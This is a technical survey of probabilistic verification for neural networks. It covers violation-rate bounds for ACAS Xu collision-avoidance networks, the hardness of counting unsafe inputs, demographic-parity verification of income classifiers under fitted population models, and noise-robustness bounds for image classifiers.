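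Property 2 covers every encounter in which the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 kilometres) away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. It requires that the score for "clear of conflict" is never the highest of the five. A network that violates the property ranks "clear of conflict" last and outputs an advisory to turn, even though the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft.

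*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate property 2. A counterexample does not show how common violations are, so Marzari and colleagues ask for the violation rate, the share of inputs in the region that violate the property. This equals the probability of a violation when inputs are uniformly distributed over the region.

### Turning proofs into a probability

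ProbabilityBounds, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, computes bounds on the probability that a property holds. It adapts ordinary branch and bound, which stops as soon as it finds a violation, so that it measures violating regions and carries on:

1. Start with the whole input region as a single undecided piece, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Take the undecided pieces with the largest probabilities. The program handles many at once, to make use of parallel hardware.
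3. Compute limits on the network's output over each of these pieces, for example with CROWN.
4. If the limits prove that the property holds throughout a piece, add the piece's probability to the lower bound. If they prove that the property fails throughout the piece, subtract its probability from the upper bound. Drop the piece in either case.
5. Split each remaining piece in two and return to step 2.

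The gap between the two bounds always equals the total probability of the undecided pieces. The program starts with the most probable undecided pieces because settling them would narrow the gap the most.

The pieces do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added. Every piece counted towards the lower bound lies inside the set of inputs where the property holds, so the total probability of these pieces cannot exceed that of the set. Likewise, the pieces subtracted from the upper bound lie inside the set of violations. Both bounds are therefore correct after every round, and a user can stop the program at any time and keep the current interval. However, Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in the sums of probabilities, so this guarantee may not hold exactly in practice.

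The method needs a formula for the probability of a box. If the inputs are independent, this is the product of the probabilities that each input lies in its side of the box. A Gaussian distribution with correlated inputs has no such formula, but one can write its inputs as Ax + μ, where the components of x are independent and standard normal, and treat this linear map as an extra first layer of the network. If an input has no upper limit, the program splits its range at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the unbounded piece is too improbable to matter.

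Boetius and colleagues also prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability under four conditions:

- The limits on the output close in on a single value as a piece shrinks to a point. This is true of interval arithmetic and CROWN.
- The program eventually splits every input that it can still split.
- It eventually examines every undecided piece that has a positive probability.
- Inputs exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property have probability zero.

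The network ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the unit square shows why the last condition matters. Its output is always exactly 0, so the property that the output is at least 0 holds with probability 1. But wherever x1 is greater than x2, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit below 0 on every piece, however small, and so never verifies the property there. The lower bound on the probability therefore never rises above 1/2. Requiring the output to be at least some tiny negative number instead would solve the problem.

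The theorem does not cover the version that Boetius and colleagues ran in their main experiments. That version uses interval arithmetic to estimate which split would tighten the output limits most, so it could in principle ignore one input forever. A variant that splits the longest side at every tenth level meets the theorem's condition and is only slightly slower.

### The calculation on a small network

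The network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), which computes the distance between its two inputs, is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit square and the property is f ≤ 0.6. The inputs that violate the property form two triangles in opposite corners of the square, each with two sides of length 0.4. Their total area is 0.16, so the true probability that the property holds is 0.84.

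We divide the square into k × k equal cells and let d be the absolute difference between a cell's column and row numbers. If d is at least 1, one of the two neurons is off throughout the cell, and interval arithmetic gives f a range from (d − 1)/k to (d + 1)/k. On the diagonal, where d = 0, the range is from 0 to 2/k. A cell is safe if the upper end of its range is at most 0.6 and unsafe if the lower end is above 0.6.

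| Grid | Cells proved safe | Cells proved unsafe | Undecided cells | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.625 to 1 |
| 8 × 8 | 44 | 6 | 14 | 0.688 to 0.906 |
| 16 × 16 | 200 | 30 | 26 | 0.781 to 0.883 |

The boundary of the property passes through every undecided cell, so even exact bounds on the output could not decide these cells. The only solution is to use smaller cells. In a deeper network, loose bounds also leave undecided some cells that lie entirely on one side of the boundary, and CROWN reduces the number of such cells.

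We can get the same bounds as the finest grid, which has 256 cells, with only 96 interval computations. We start with the 16 cells of the 4 × 4 grid, then twice divide only the undecided cells into four, which takes 24 computations in the first round and 56 in the second.

Even with this saving, the number of inputs remains the main difficulty. The boundary has one fewer dimension than the input space, so with n inputs, halving the side of every cell halves the undecided probability but multiplies the number of undecided cells by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. For two inputs the factor is 2, which roughly fits the 6, 14 and 26 undecided cells in the table. The factor is 16 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, 256 for nine inputs, and about 5 × 10²³⁵ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

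### Counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete

Marzari and colleagues show that even a cleverer method than splitting into boxes is unlikely to avoid this growth on all networks, though it might on some. They prove that counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is exactly as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Probabilistic verification is therefore #P-hard.

Counting requires a finite number of inputs, so they round each input to a fixed number of digits. In the example, steps of 0.01 give 10,201 possible inputs. Of these, 1,640 (16.1%) violate f ≤ 0.6, close to the true rate of 16%.

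The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. Marzari and colleagues turn the formula into a network using the construction from the hardness proof in *Reluplex*, and show that every assignment of truth values that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. Counting the unsafe inputs is therefore the same as counting the satisfying assignments, which is a well-known #P-complete problem. The correspondence has to be one-to-one because if some assignments produced one unsafe input and others produced ten, we could still tell whether the formula has a solution by checking for an unsafe input, but we couldn't read the number of solutions from the number of unsafe inputs.

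Like the hardness of ordinary verification, this result is about the worst case as problems grow, so it does not rule out good bounds for a network with five inputs. The exact algorithm in the same paper uses a complete verifier to check whether each piece of the input region contains a violation and whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. If a piece contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half. Even on small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the algorithm took between 196 and 234 minutes for two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours for five.

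Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer a randomised method, CountingProVe. It samples some unsafe inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count, then multiplies the count by 2 for every cut. An unsafe input remains after s random choices with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the estimate is right on average wherever the cuts fall. To get a lower bound on the violation rate, the program divides the estimate by 2^β for a small number β. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, so the bound from a single run exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β).

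The program keeps the lowest result of t runs, which is too high only if every run overshot. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this happens with probability at most 1/128. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives the upper bound.

### Results for property 2

CountingProVe took about four hours for each of five ACAS Xu networks and returned intervals between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points wide. For network 2,7, it placed the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. Boetius and colleagues later ran ProbabilityBounds on the same property using a four-core processor from 2013 and no graphics card. After one minute, its interval for network 2,7 was 1.27% to 4.31%. The one-minute intervals were narrower than CountingProVe's for three of the five networks and less than half a percentage point wider for the other two. They are also guaranteed to contain the true violation rate, whereas CountingProVe's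 have some chance of error.

They also compared ProbabilityBounds with two newer tools. ProVe_SLR is a parallel branch-and-bound program that computes the violation rate exactly. ε-ProVe estimates the range of outputs on each box from random samples instead of proving it, so its upper bound is sound only with some confidence, 99.9% in this comparison.

| Network | ProbabilityBounds, 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour | ProVe_SLR, exact rate | ε-ProVe, upper bound |
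|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

Boetius and colleagues took ProVe_SLR's running times from its developers, who used a much newer processor and a graphics card. For many purposes, an interval computed in a minute is more useful than an exact rate computed in nine hours. If the requirement is a violation rate below 3%, for example, ten seconds are enough to show that network 4,3 meets it.

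The table understates ε-ProVe's performance. In a comparison on all 36 networks to which property 2 applies, its upper bound for network 4,3 was 2.43% after 41 seconds. ε-ProVe's upper bound was tighter than the one-minute bound of ProbabilityBounds for 20 of the networks. ProbabilityBounds had the tighter bound for the other 16, and it was also faster for 13 of those. The difference was largest where violations are very rare. For four networks, ε-ProVe returned an upper bound of 0.00% after one second, while the upper bounds from ProbabilityBounds were still between 0.54% and 1.37% after a minute.

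Plain sampling is also a strong alternative. With about 400,000 random inputs, it can estimate a probability to within 0.31 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, an interval as narrow as the one-hour result for network 4,3. A computer can run that many inputs through a 300-neuron network in well under a minute. The extra hour of computation therefore removes only the 0.1% chance that the sampled interval misses the true probability.

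Narrowing the interval much further would take too long. If halving the gap takes 16 times as much work, then running for an hour instead of ten seconds, which is 360 times as long, should shrink the gap by a factor of about 4.4. The gap for network 4,3 shrank by almost exactly that factor, from 2.74 to 0.62 points. At this rate, reaching a gap of 0.06 points would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year. The rule is rough, and the gap for network 4,9 shrank much faster, from 3.31 to 0.21 points. On two other ACAS Xu properties, 7 and 8, the upper bounds on the violation rate were still 30% and 15% after an hour, and the lower bounds were still zero.

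The violation rate of 1.43% assumes a uniform distribution, which gives every combination of distance, angles and speeds in the region the same weight. Real air traffic is not spread evenly over these combinations, so the share of real encounters with distant, slow intruders that end in a wrong instruction could differ from 1.43%.

### Robustness with two varying inputs

The number of inputs that vary matters more than the total number of inputs. Boetius and colleagues repeated an experiment that the developers of SpaceScanner, an earlier sound tool, designed for network 1,1. It starts from 25 reference encounters, five for each instruction, and varies the first two inputs by up to 5% of their full range while the other three stay fixed. Bounding the probability of each of the five instructions around each encounter gives 125 problems.

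ProbabilityBounds narrowed the gap to 0.1 points in 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. SpaceScanner's developers reported an average of 33 minutes per problem on a server processor with 46 threads. SpaceScanner divides the inputs into polytopes, regions with flat but possibly sloping faces, whose probabilities are harder to compute than those of boxes. But the two experiments used different encounters. The training data for ACAS Xu is not public, so Boetius and colleagues drew their reference encounters at random. They could not run SpaceScanner on these encounters because its code is not public either.

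"Clear of conflict" was the most probable instruction around all 25 encounters, including the 20 where the network's original instruction was to turn. Its probability ranged from 62% to 100%. SpaceScanner's developers had reached a different conclusion about the network, and Boetius and colleagues point out that 25 encounters are too few to settle the disagreement.

### Gaussian inputs and better places to cut

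Halving a box is simple, but the cut rarely falls in the best place. In the small example, cuts at x1 = 0.4 and x1 = 0.6 isolate a vertical strip that contains a fifth of the probability. Linear bounds prove f ≤ 0.6 on the whole strip in one step. Repeated halving never cuts at 0.4 or 0.6, so it needs many smaller pieces to cover the same strip.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to find better cuts. They assume Gaussian inputs and divide the input space into probabilistic hulls, which are boxes aligned with the axes of the distribution. The program picks the most probable undecided hull and runs the network on random points inside it. If it finds both safe and unsafe outputs, it draws more points and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the boundary of the property. It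 then fits a regression tree, which separates points with different outputs through a series of cuts, each on a single input. The leaves of the tree become the new hulls, and CROWN checks each one. The samples only influence where the cuts fall, so an unlucky sample can slow the program but cannot make the bounds wrong.

Li and colleagues compared this method with ProbStar, which follows the input distribution through a ReLU network and divides it into regions where the network is linear. They ran both on nine ACAS Xu networks and ignored any region with a probability below 0.00001. Three of the results show the pattern:

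| Network | Regression trees: probability of a safe output | ProbStar: probability of a safe output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,6 | 98.47% to 100.00% (47 s) | 93.37% to 99.72% (316 s) |
| 3,1 | 92.33% to 97.21% (190 s) | 91.39% to 96.95% (274 s) |
| 4,7 | 91.34% to 97.93% (382 s) | 87.85% to 97.92% (436 s) |

The regression trees gave a narrower interval than ProbStar on all nine networks and were faster every time, although they ran on a graphics card while ProbStar used only the processor. But ProbStar's upper bound was tighter on eight networks and equal on the ninth, so it proved more of the probability unsafe, while the regression trees proved more of it safe. ProbStar's upper bound is probably tighter because its regions can have sloping faces that follow the boundary of an unsafe area, which boxes fill poorly. The regression trees are therefore better suited to guaranteeing safety, and ProbStar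 to showing that a network is unsafe. Combining the better bound from each gives 92.33% to 96.95% for network 3,1, provided that ProbStar's probabilities are accurate, since they have to be estimated numerically for regions with sloping faces.

Li and colleagues describe property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the best instruction, but the standard version forbids it as the worst. Their safe probabilities above 90% suggest that they tested the standard version, because a network should normally choose "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. If so, the probability that network 3,1 violates the property depends on the input distribution. Boetius and colleagues prove that it is at most 2.74% for uniform inputs, and Li and colleagues prove that it is at least 2.79% for Gaussian inputs.

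Their comparison also includes plain branch and bound, for which they cite Boetius and colleagues. It exceeded the two-hour limit on all nine networks. Three differences between the experiments may explain why ProbabilityBounds had produced useful bounds within a minute. In their comparison, the inputs were Gaussian instead of uniform. The program also had to continue until no undecided piece had a probability above 0.00001, whereas Boetius and colleagues stopped at a time limit and reported the bounds they had. The baseline always split the longest side, a rule that Boetius and colleagues had already found solved 8 of 18 problems in a fairness benchmark, while their own rule solved all 18.

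Branch and bound has valid bounds at every moment, so it still gives an interval when it times out. Li and colleagues report such intervals for a second set of nine networks, trained to imitate ACAS Xu networks but with the tanh activation function, which ProbStar cannot handle. After 30 minutes, the baseline's interval for network 1,6 was 93.97% to 100%, while the regression trees reached 98.15% to 99.95% in 264 seconds. Both methods finished on network 3,1, the baseline in 1,413 seconds and the regression trees in 68. The regression trees gave narrower intervals on all nine networks.

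So sampling finds better cuts than halving the longest side. Nobody has run it and the splitting rule of ProbabilityBounds on the same problem with the same stopping rule, so it is not known whether sampling beats that rule too. Li and colleagues chose their settings from 250 combinations by testing them on network 1,6, one of the nine in the comparison, so the other eight networks are a fairer test.

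The method quickly weakens as the number of inputs grows. Li and colleagues also tested two networks that control the landing of a rocket and have nine inputs. With a coarser cutoff of 0.001, the intervals were 8 to 65 percentage points wide, compared with 36 to 83 for ProbStar. An interval 65 points wide gives very little information about whether the rocket is safe.

### Learning the safe region from samples

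If even narrow sound intervals are too hard to compute, one can give up certainty and use samples to decide which boxes to accept, as ε-ProVe does. The accepted boxes describe the preimage of the property, which is the set of inputs whose outputs satisfy it. They are more informative than a probability because they also show where the network is safe. But ε-ProVe builds a single decision tree, which tends to split the preimage into very many boxes.

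*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduces RF-ProVe, which replaces the single tree with a forest of shallow ones. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network and trains each tree on a different random selection of them. It then collects the leaves in which every sampled input has the desired output. Such a leaf may still contain unsampled inputs that lack the desired output, so RF-ProVe draws n new points inside it and rejects the leaf if any of them lacks that output.

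The number n comes from the zero-failure calculation for a test set, applied to a single box. It takes 1,379 points to show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box satisfies the property.

The experiment's test set included three control tasks and VCAS, another collection of aircraft collision avoidance networks. On VCAS, an exact method needed 131 polytopes and 6,352 seconds on average. PREMAP, a sound method that aims to cover only part of the preimage, reached 90.8% coverage with 15 boxes in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe reached 90.5%, also with 15 boxes, in 0.3 seconds, and 0.06% of the volume it returned was wrong. ε-ProVe needed 122 boxes for the same coverage.

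The advantage was greater on the hardest control task, Dubinsrejoin, where the target was 90% coverage. PREMAP stopped at 78.7% after 656 seconds and 1,002 boxes. ε-ProVe produced 4,929 boxes and ran into memory problems at 85%. RF-ProVe met the target in 66 seconds with 136 boxes and an error of 0.3%. Without the second round of sampling, the error rose to 3.4%.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The sample size n is calculated to allow each box a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, but a forest may produce thousands of boxes. For 32,000 candidates, the same correction as for choosing among several networks raises n from 1,379 to 3,448, which would still be practical. A more serious problem is that the program accepts a leaf without new samples if it already contains n training points. The leaf was selected because those points were all safe, so they are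 not an independent test.

RF-ProVe also has a theorem about coverage, but the experiments do not meet its conditions. With four inputs and trees of depth five, the theorem requires more than 1.4 billion training points, and the experiments used 20,000. The reported coverage therefore comes from a separate sample of 10,000 points.

These weaknesses matter less if a sound verifier does the final check. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a forest of this kind to find states where a control system's safety certificate fails, retrains the certificate on those states, and uses a mixed-integer program for the final proof.

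## Income prediction: proving fairness under a model of the population

A fairness requirement for a network that predicts incomes or screens loan applicants concerns how often the network accepts members of different groups. The splitting algorithm that bounds the probability of an unsafe aircraft instruction can also bound these acceptance rates, given a probability distribution over people. Researchers usually fit this distribution to census data, so the proof applies to the fitted distribution rather than to the actual population.

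### Demographic parity as a verification problem

Demographic parity requires a network to accept people from different groups at similar rates. Boetius and colleagues define it as

P(accepted | disadvantaged) / P(accepted | advantaged) ≥ γ,

where the threshold γ is commonly 0.8. If a network accepts 30% of men, for example, it must accept at least 24% of women. The ratio goes back to a recommendation of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) in *Quantifying Program Bias*. A stricter variant counts only qualified people in both groups.

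The splitting algorithm bounds the probability that a condition holds, not a conditional probability, so Boetius and colleagues rewrite the ratio with four ordinary probabilities. Let p1 be the probability that a random person is disadvantaged and accepted, and p2 the probability that the person is disadvantaged. Let p3 and p4 be the same two probabilities for the advantaged group. The requirement becomes

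(p1 × p4) / (p2 × p3) ≥ γ.

Only p1 and p3 depend on the network. The other two are the group sizes, which the program can compute exactly by splitting once on the attribute that defines the groups.

### Interval arithmetic on the probabilities

The full program, PV, bounds all four probabilities in parallel. After each round, it applies interval arithmetic to the probabilities, as it did earlier to the neurons. The lower bound on a ratio of positive numbers is the smallest numerator divided by the largest denominator, and the upper bound is the largest numerator divided by the smallest denominator.

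Suppose that after some rounds the acceptance rate lies in [0.20, 0.24] for women and in [0.26, 0.30] for men. The ratio then lies between 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 and 0.24/0.26 = 0.92. Since 0.8 is inside this interval, PV keeps splitting. If the rates narrow to [0.215, 0.220] and [0.262, 0.266], the ratio lies between 0.81 and 0.84, which proves the property. An upper limit below 0.8 would have disproved it.

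Each rate appears only once in the ratio, so the division adds no further looseness to the bounds. But PV needs narrow intervals when the true ratio is close to the threshold. A ratio of 0.82 is only 2.5% above the threshold of 0.8, so the relative errors of the two rates can total at most about 2.4%. If the ratio is exactly 0.8, PV may never finish, and Boetius and colleagues exclude this case from their proof that PV is complete.

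### FairSquare and its input models

Albarghouthi and colleagues built FairSquare, the first verifier for this kind of property, in 2017. It takes a program that makes decisions and a program that generates random people, which they call the population model. The population model is the input model of the guarantee.

Their introductory example is a hiring rule. In the population model, about 16% of applicants belong to a minority, and minority applicants attend colleges ranked five places lower on average. The rule hires anyone who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. The rule never uses ethnicity, yet FairSquare proved that the ratio of minority to non-minority hiring rates is below 0.9, the example's fairness threshold. When Albarghouthi and colleagues reduced the influence of college rank by multiplying experience by five, FairSquare proved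 that the ratio is above 0.9.

FairSquare translates both programs into a logical formula and uses a constraint solver to find boxes of inputs that lie entirely inside the region of interest, such as the set of minority applicants who get the job. It enlarges each box as far as possible in every direction and, like PV, adds up the probabilities of separate boxes to get its bounds.

In the main experiment, Albarghouthi and colleagues tested 13 small programs (decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks) that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The disadvantaged group was women and the threshold was 0.85. They tested each program under three input models fitted to the same data. In the first, all variables are independent. The second is a Bayesian network, in which arrows join the variables and each variable's probability distribution depends on the values of the variables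 that point to it. The third adds the rule that nobody has more years of education than years of age.

| Input model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent variables | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Bayesian network with the age rule | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Six programs were fair under the first model and unfair under the second. The first model treats sex as independent of education and age, so any program that ignores sex accepts men and women at the same rate and is trivially fair. The Bayesian networks include correlations with sex, and under them several decision trees that never use sex were unfair. Two programs modified to favour women were fair under all three models, but the changes lowered their accuracy on the training data by one to three percentage points.

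Several newer tools avoid having to choose an input model by proving individual fairness, which in its simplest form requires that changing only a person's sex or race never changes the decision. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from networks that a verifier has proved individually fair on the whole input space. PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), searches for pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute and receive different decisions. If its encoding of the network is exact and the search is exhaustive, finding no such pair proves the network individually fair. In one dataset of law students, *Correct-By-Construction* found that an ordinarily trained network violated individual fairness for more than 74% of test cases. But as Boetius and colleagues point out, a network that never receives the protected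 attribute satisfies this property trivially. The hiring rule above is individually fair in this sense but fails demographic parity.

### Faster proofs, and a problem with negative ages

Boetius and colleagues ran PV and FairSquare on the three neural networks from this experiment, which have two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons. They tested each network with three input models and two versions of parity, one for everyone and one for people aged at least 18, for a total of 18 problems. PV solved all 18. FairSquare reached the 15-minute time limit on four, which PV solved in at most 56 seconds each. On the other 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. PV is faster mostly because it replaces the constraint solver with simple splits and bounds that are quick to compute, such as CROWN.

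PV proved all 18 fairness properties. The proofs were correct for the input models, but those models used normal distributions for age, education and capital gains, which give some probability to impossible values such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the variables to realistic ranges, three of the 18 verdicts changed from fair to unfair, and a fourth problem was still undecided after 15 minutes. All four problems involved the three-input network with a Bayesian network as the input model.

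### MiniACSIncome

To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues created MiniACSIncome, a benchmark based on 102,621 records from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. The task is again to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the property to verify is parity between women and men. The benchmark has eight versions, each with one more input variable than the last and its own network with ten hidden neurons.

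| Variables | Variable added | Possible inputs | PV's running time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sex | 2 | 16 s | Unfair |
| 2 | Class of worker | 16 | 41 s | Unfair |
| 3 | Education | 382 | 121 s | Unfair |
| 4 | Weekly working hours | 38,000 | 219 s | Unfair |
| 5 | Marital status | 190,000 | 367 s | Unfair |
| 6 | Race | 1.7 million | 675 s | Unfair |
| 7 | Relationship in household | 31 million | 1,314 s | Unfair |
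| 8 | Age | 2.4 billion | Over an hour | Undecided |

The first network has little choice. It predicts a high income for every man and for no woman, so its ratio is 0.

All the variables are discrete, so one could also run the network on every possible input and add up the probabilities. This enumeration was faster than PV with up to three variables and slower with four or more. PV scales better because it can settle many inputs with one bound. Adding each of the fourth to seventh variables multiplied the number of inputs by between 5 and 18 but less than doubled PV's running time. But the comparison depends on the implementation. Running a ten-neuron network on 2.4 billion inputs takes about three trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds, so a well-optimised enumeration might solve even the last version.

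For the four-variable version, Boetius and colleagues trained 19 more networks, with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer or up to ten layers of ten neurons, and PV's running time barely changed. They warn against reading much into this. A larger network is harder to verify if its decision boundary is more complicated, and the larger networks probably didn't need a complicated boundary here, since none was more accurate than the ten-neuron network, at 75%. According to PV, only two of the 20 networks satisfied parity, those with 2,000 and 3,000 neurons.

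### From the fitted model to real applicants

Every verdict in the table holds for the Bayesian network that Boetius and colleagues fitted to the records. They drew the arrows themselves and estimated each variable's probabilities from the matching records, so the distribution of education among white men, for example, comes from the white men in the data. The model has to simplify because there are billions of possible combinations of values and only about 100,000 records, so most combinations never occur in the data. Where age influences another variable, the model distinguishes only three age groups (17 to 34, 35 to 59 and 60 to 95), so an 18-year-old in the model is as likely to be married as a 34-year-old, other things being equal.

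The proof assumes these simplifications are true, so any error in them carries over to the conclusion, and an hour of extra splitting would not correct it. In the worked example, PV proved that the ratio was at least 0.81. If the population model misplaces just 1% of the probability within each group, the true acceptance rate could be as low as 0.205 for women and as high as 0.276 for men, a ratio of 0.74.

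Boetius and colleagues checked the fit by comparing each variable's distribution and each pair's correlation with those in the data, and judged the match reasonable. But neither check covers combinations of three or more variables, which can affect a network's decision. The researchers also warn that in a real audit, the input model should not come from the data used to train the network. Either domain experts should construct it carefully, or an auditor could choose a distribution because it is likely to expose unfairness.

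The alternative is to estimate the ratio from people who were not in the network's training data. Boetius and colleagues kept 30% of the records for testing, about 31,000 people, and report each network's precision and recall by sex. A network's acceptance rate for a group equals the group's share of high earners, times recall, divided by precision. The shares of high earners can be worked out from the one-variable network's results. It accepts all men, which is correct for 44% of them, and rejects all women, which is correct for 72% of them, so 44% of the men and 28% of the women are high earners.

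| Network | Women accepted | Men accepted | Ratio on test data | 99.9% confidence interval | PV's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 variables, 10 neurons | 23% | 46% | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.56 | Undecided |
| 4 variables, 2,000 neurons | 28% | 47% | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.65 | Fair |
| 4 variables, 3,000 neurons | 32% | 49% | 0.66 | 0.61 to 0.72 | Fair |

The confidence intervals come from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each sex separately. Rounding in the published percentages is too small to bring any of these ratios up to 0.8. The held-out sample therefore shows that the eight-variable network is unfair at a threshold of 0.8, which PV could not settle in an hour.

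If PV used the usual threshold of 0.8, the networks in the other two rows were proved fair but are unfair to the people in the survey, and the fitted model overstates the ratio by at least 0.14 for one and 0.21 for the other. A lower threshold would explain some or all of the difference. Whatever the threshold, a reader who took "fair" to mean a ratio of at least 0.8 among real people would be wrong about both networks.

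### When a proof is worth having

A held-out sample needs no model of the population, but it gives imprecise results for small groups. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 18 income classifiers on 78,266 Californians from the same survey, using the largest difference in acceptance rates between any two of five racial groups. The most accurate classifier had a gap of 35 percentage points and an accuracy of 82%, while a variant with a gap of 5 points had an accuracy of 62%. The smallest group makes up 3.6% of the sample, or about 2,800 people. For predicting the rates for new people, Hoeffding's inequality gives this group a margin of about 4 points at 99.9% confidence across the five groups, which is small relative to the 35-point gap but almost as large as the 5-point one. A fitted population model has the same problem, because its estimates for the smallest group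 come from the same few people.

Neither approach corrects a sample that misrepresents the population. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) also uses the Californian records but leaves out the survey weights that would make them representative, so it limits its results to the filtered sample.

One can also draw random people from the input model and count how many the network accepts. VeriFair, introduced in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), does this until the sample is large enough to give a verdict with a chosen, very small probability of error. Mistakes in the input model can make this verdict wrong about the real population, as they can with a proof, and for census data they are likely to cause far more error than the sampling.

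The case for a proof is strongest when the input model is the standard to meet. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes a hypothetical government agency that publishes a population model, perhaps generated from census data, and requires organisations to show that their hiring or lending programs are fair under it. An organisation would not have to worry about fitting error, since the law would refer to the model, and it could repeat the proof whenever the agency updated the model. The agency would still have to ensure that the model resembled the country's population, or require a proof covering a whole family of similar distributions.

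Such a scheme would need verifiers that can handle more than seven or eight variables, and some recent methods for probabilistic verification would not apply. The regression-tree method of Li and colleagues assumes Gaussian inputs, which rules out variables such as marital status. *Probabilistic ML Verification* (2024) proposes a more general framework that accepts mixtures of continuous and discrete variables, including distributions learned from data, and applies it to group fairness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes another approach that encodes group fairness as a logical satisfiability problem with random variables and gives explicit error bounds.

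## Image classifiers under random noise: splitting on neurons instead of inputs

An image classifier has far more inputs than the aircraft and income networks. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. The usual probabilistic question is how likely the network is to still classify a given image correctly if a camera adds a small random error to every pixel. Verifiers can bound this probability by splitting the problem according to which neurons are active, instead of splitting the range of each pixel.

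### Why halving pixels does not work

When a network has hundreds of inputs, splitting one input's range barely narrows any neuron's interval. If a first-layer neuron has 784 weights of equal size, each pixel contributes 1/784 of the interval's width, so halving one pixel's range narrows the interval by 1/1,568, or 0.06%. Halving the ranges of ten pixels produces 1,024 boxes, and in each box the interval keeps 99.4% of its original width.

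Splitting on neurons is better than splitting on inputs, because small amounts of noise leave many neurons stable and only the unstable ones need to be split.

### A probability from a single linear bound

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, showed how to bound the probability without any splitting. Let g(x) be the margin, meaning the score of the right class minus the score of one wrong class. CROWN gives a linear function a·x + d that lies below g throughout a box of radius ε around the image. Wherever this function is positive, g is positive too, so for a noisy image X

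P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(a·X + d > 0).

The right-hand side is easy to bound because a·X + d is a weighted sum of noisy pixels. The linear function above g gives an upper bound on the probability in the same way.

Let μ be the value of the lower function at the clean image, and let ‖a‖₂ be the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each pixel, independently, the sum is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ‖a‖₂, and its probability of being positive is in any statistical table. If the errors are independent, symmetric and never larger than ε, and μ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality gives

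P(g(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²)).

A worst-case proof requires μ to exceed ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, because an attacker can push every pixel in the harmful direction at once. Random errors mostly cancel, so for a probability of 99.99%, μ only has to reach 4.3ε‖a‖₂. If all 784 weights have the same size, ‖a‖₁ is 28 times ‖a‖₂, and the probabilistic threshold is 6.5 times lower than the worst-case one.

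The improvement in practice was much smaller. Weng and colleagues compared the largest radius they could verify with 99.99% probability to the largest they could verify in the worst case, averaged over ten images. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the radius rose from 0.0316 to 0.0556, a 76% gain. The gain was 34% with four layers and 11% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The linear bound has to hold over the whole box, and it gets looser as the box grows. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the radius on the two-layer network only from 0.0556 to 0.0582, so the looseness of the bound limits the radius here, and the noise has little effect.

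The formula is most useful for rare failures. μ must be at least 4.3 times ε‖a‖₂ for a permitted failure rate of one in ten thousand, and 6.4 times for one in a billion. Establishing the one-in-a-billion rate with 99.9% confidence by sampling would take about 6.9 billion noisy copies, even if none failed.

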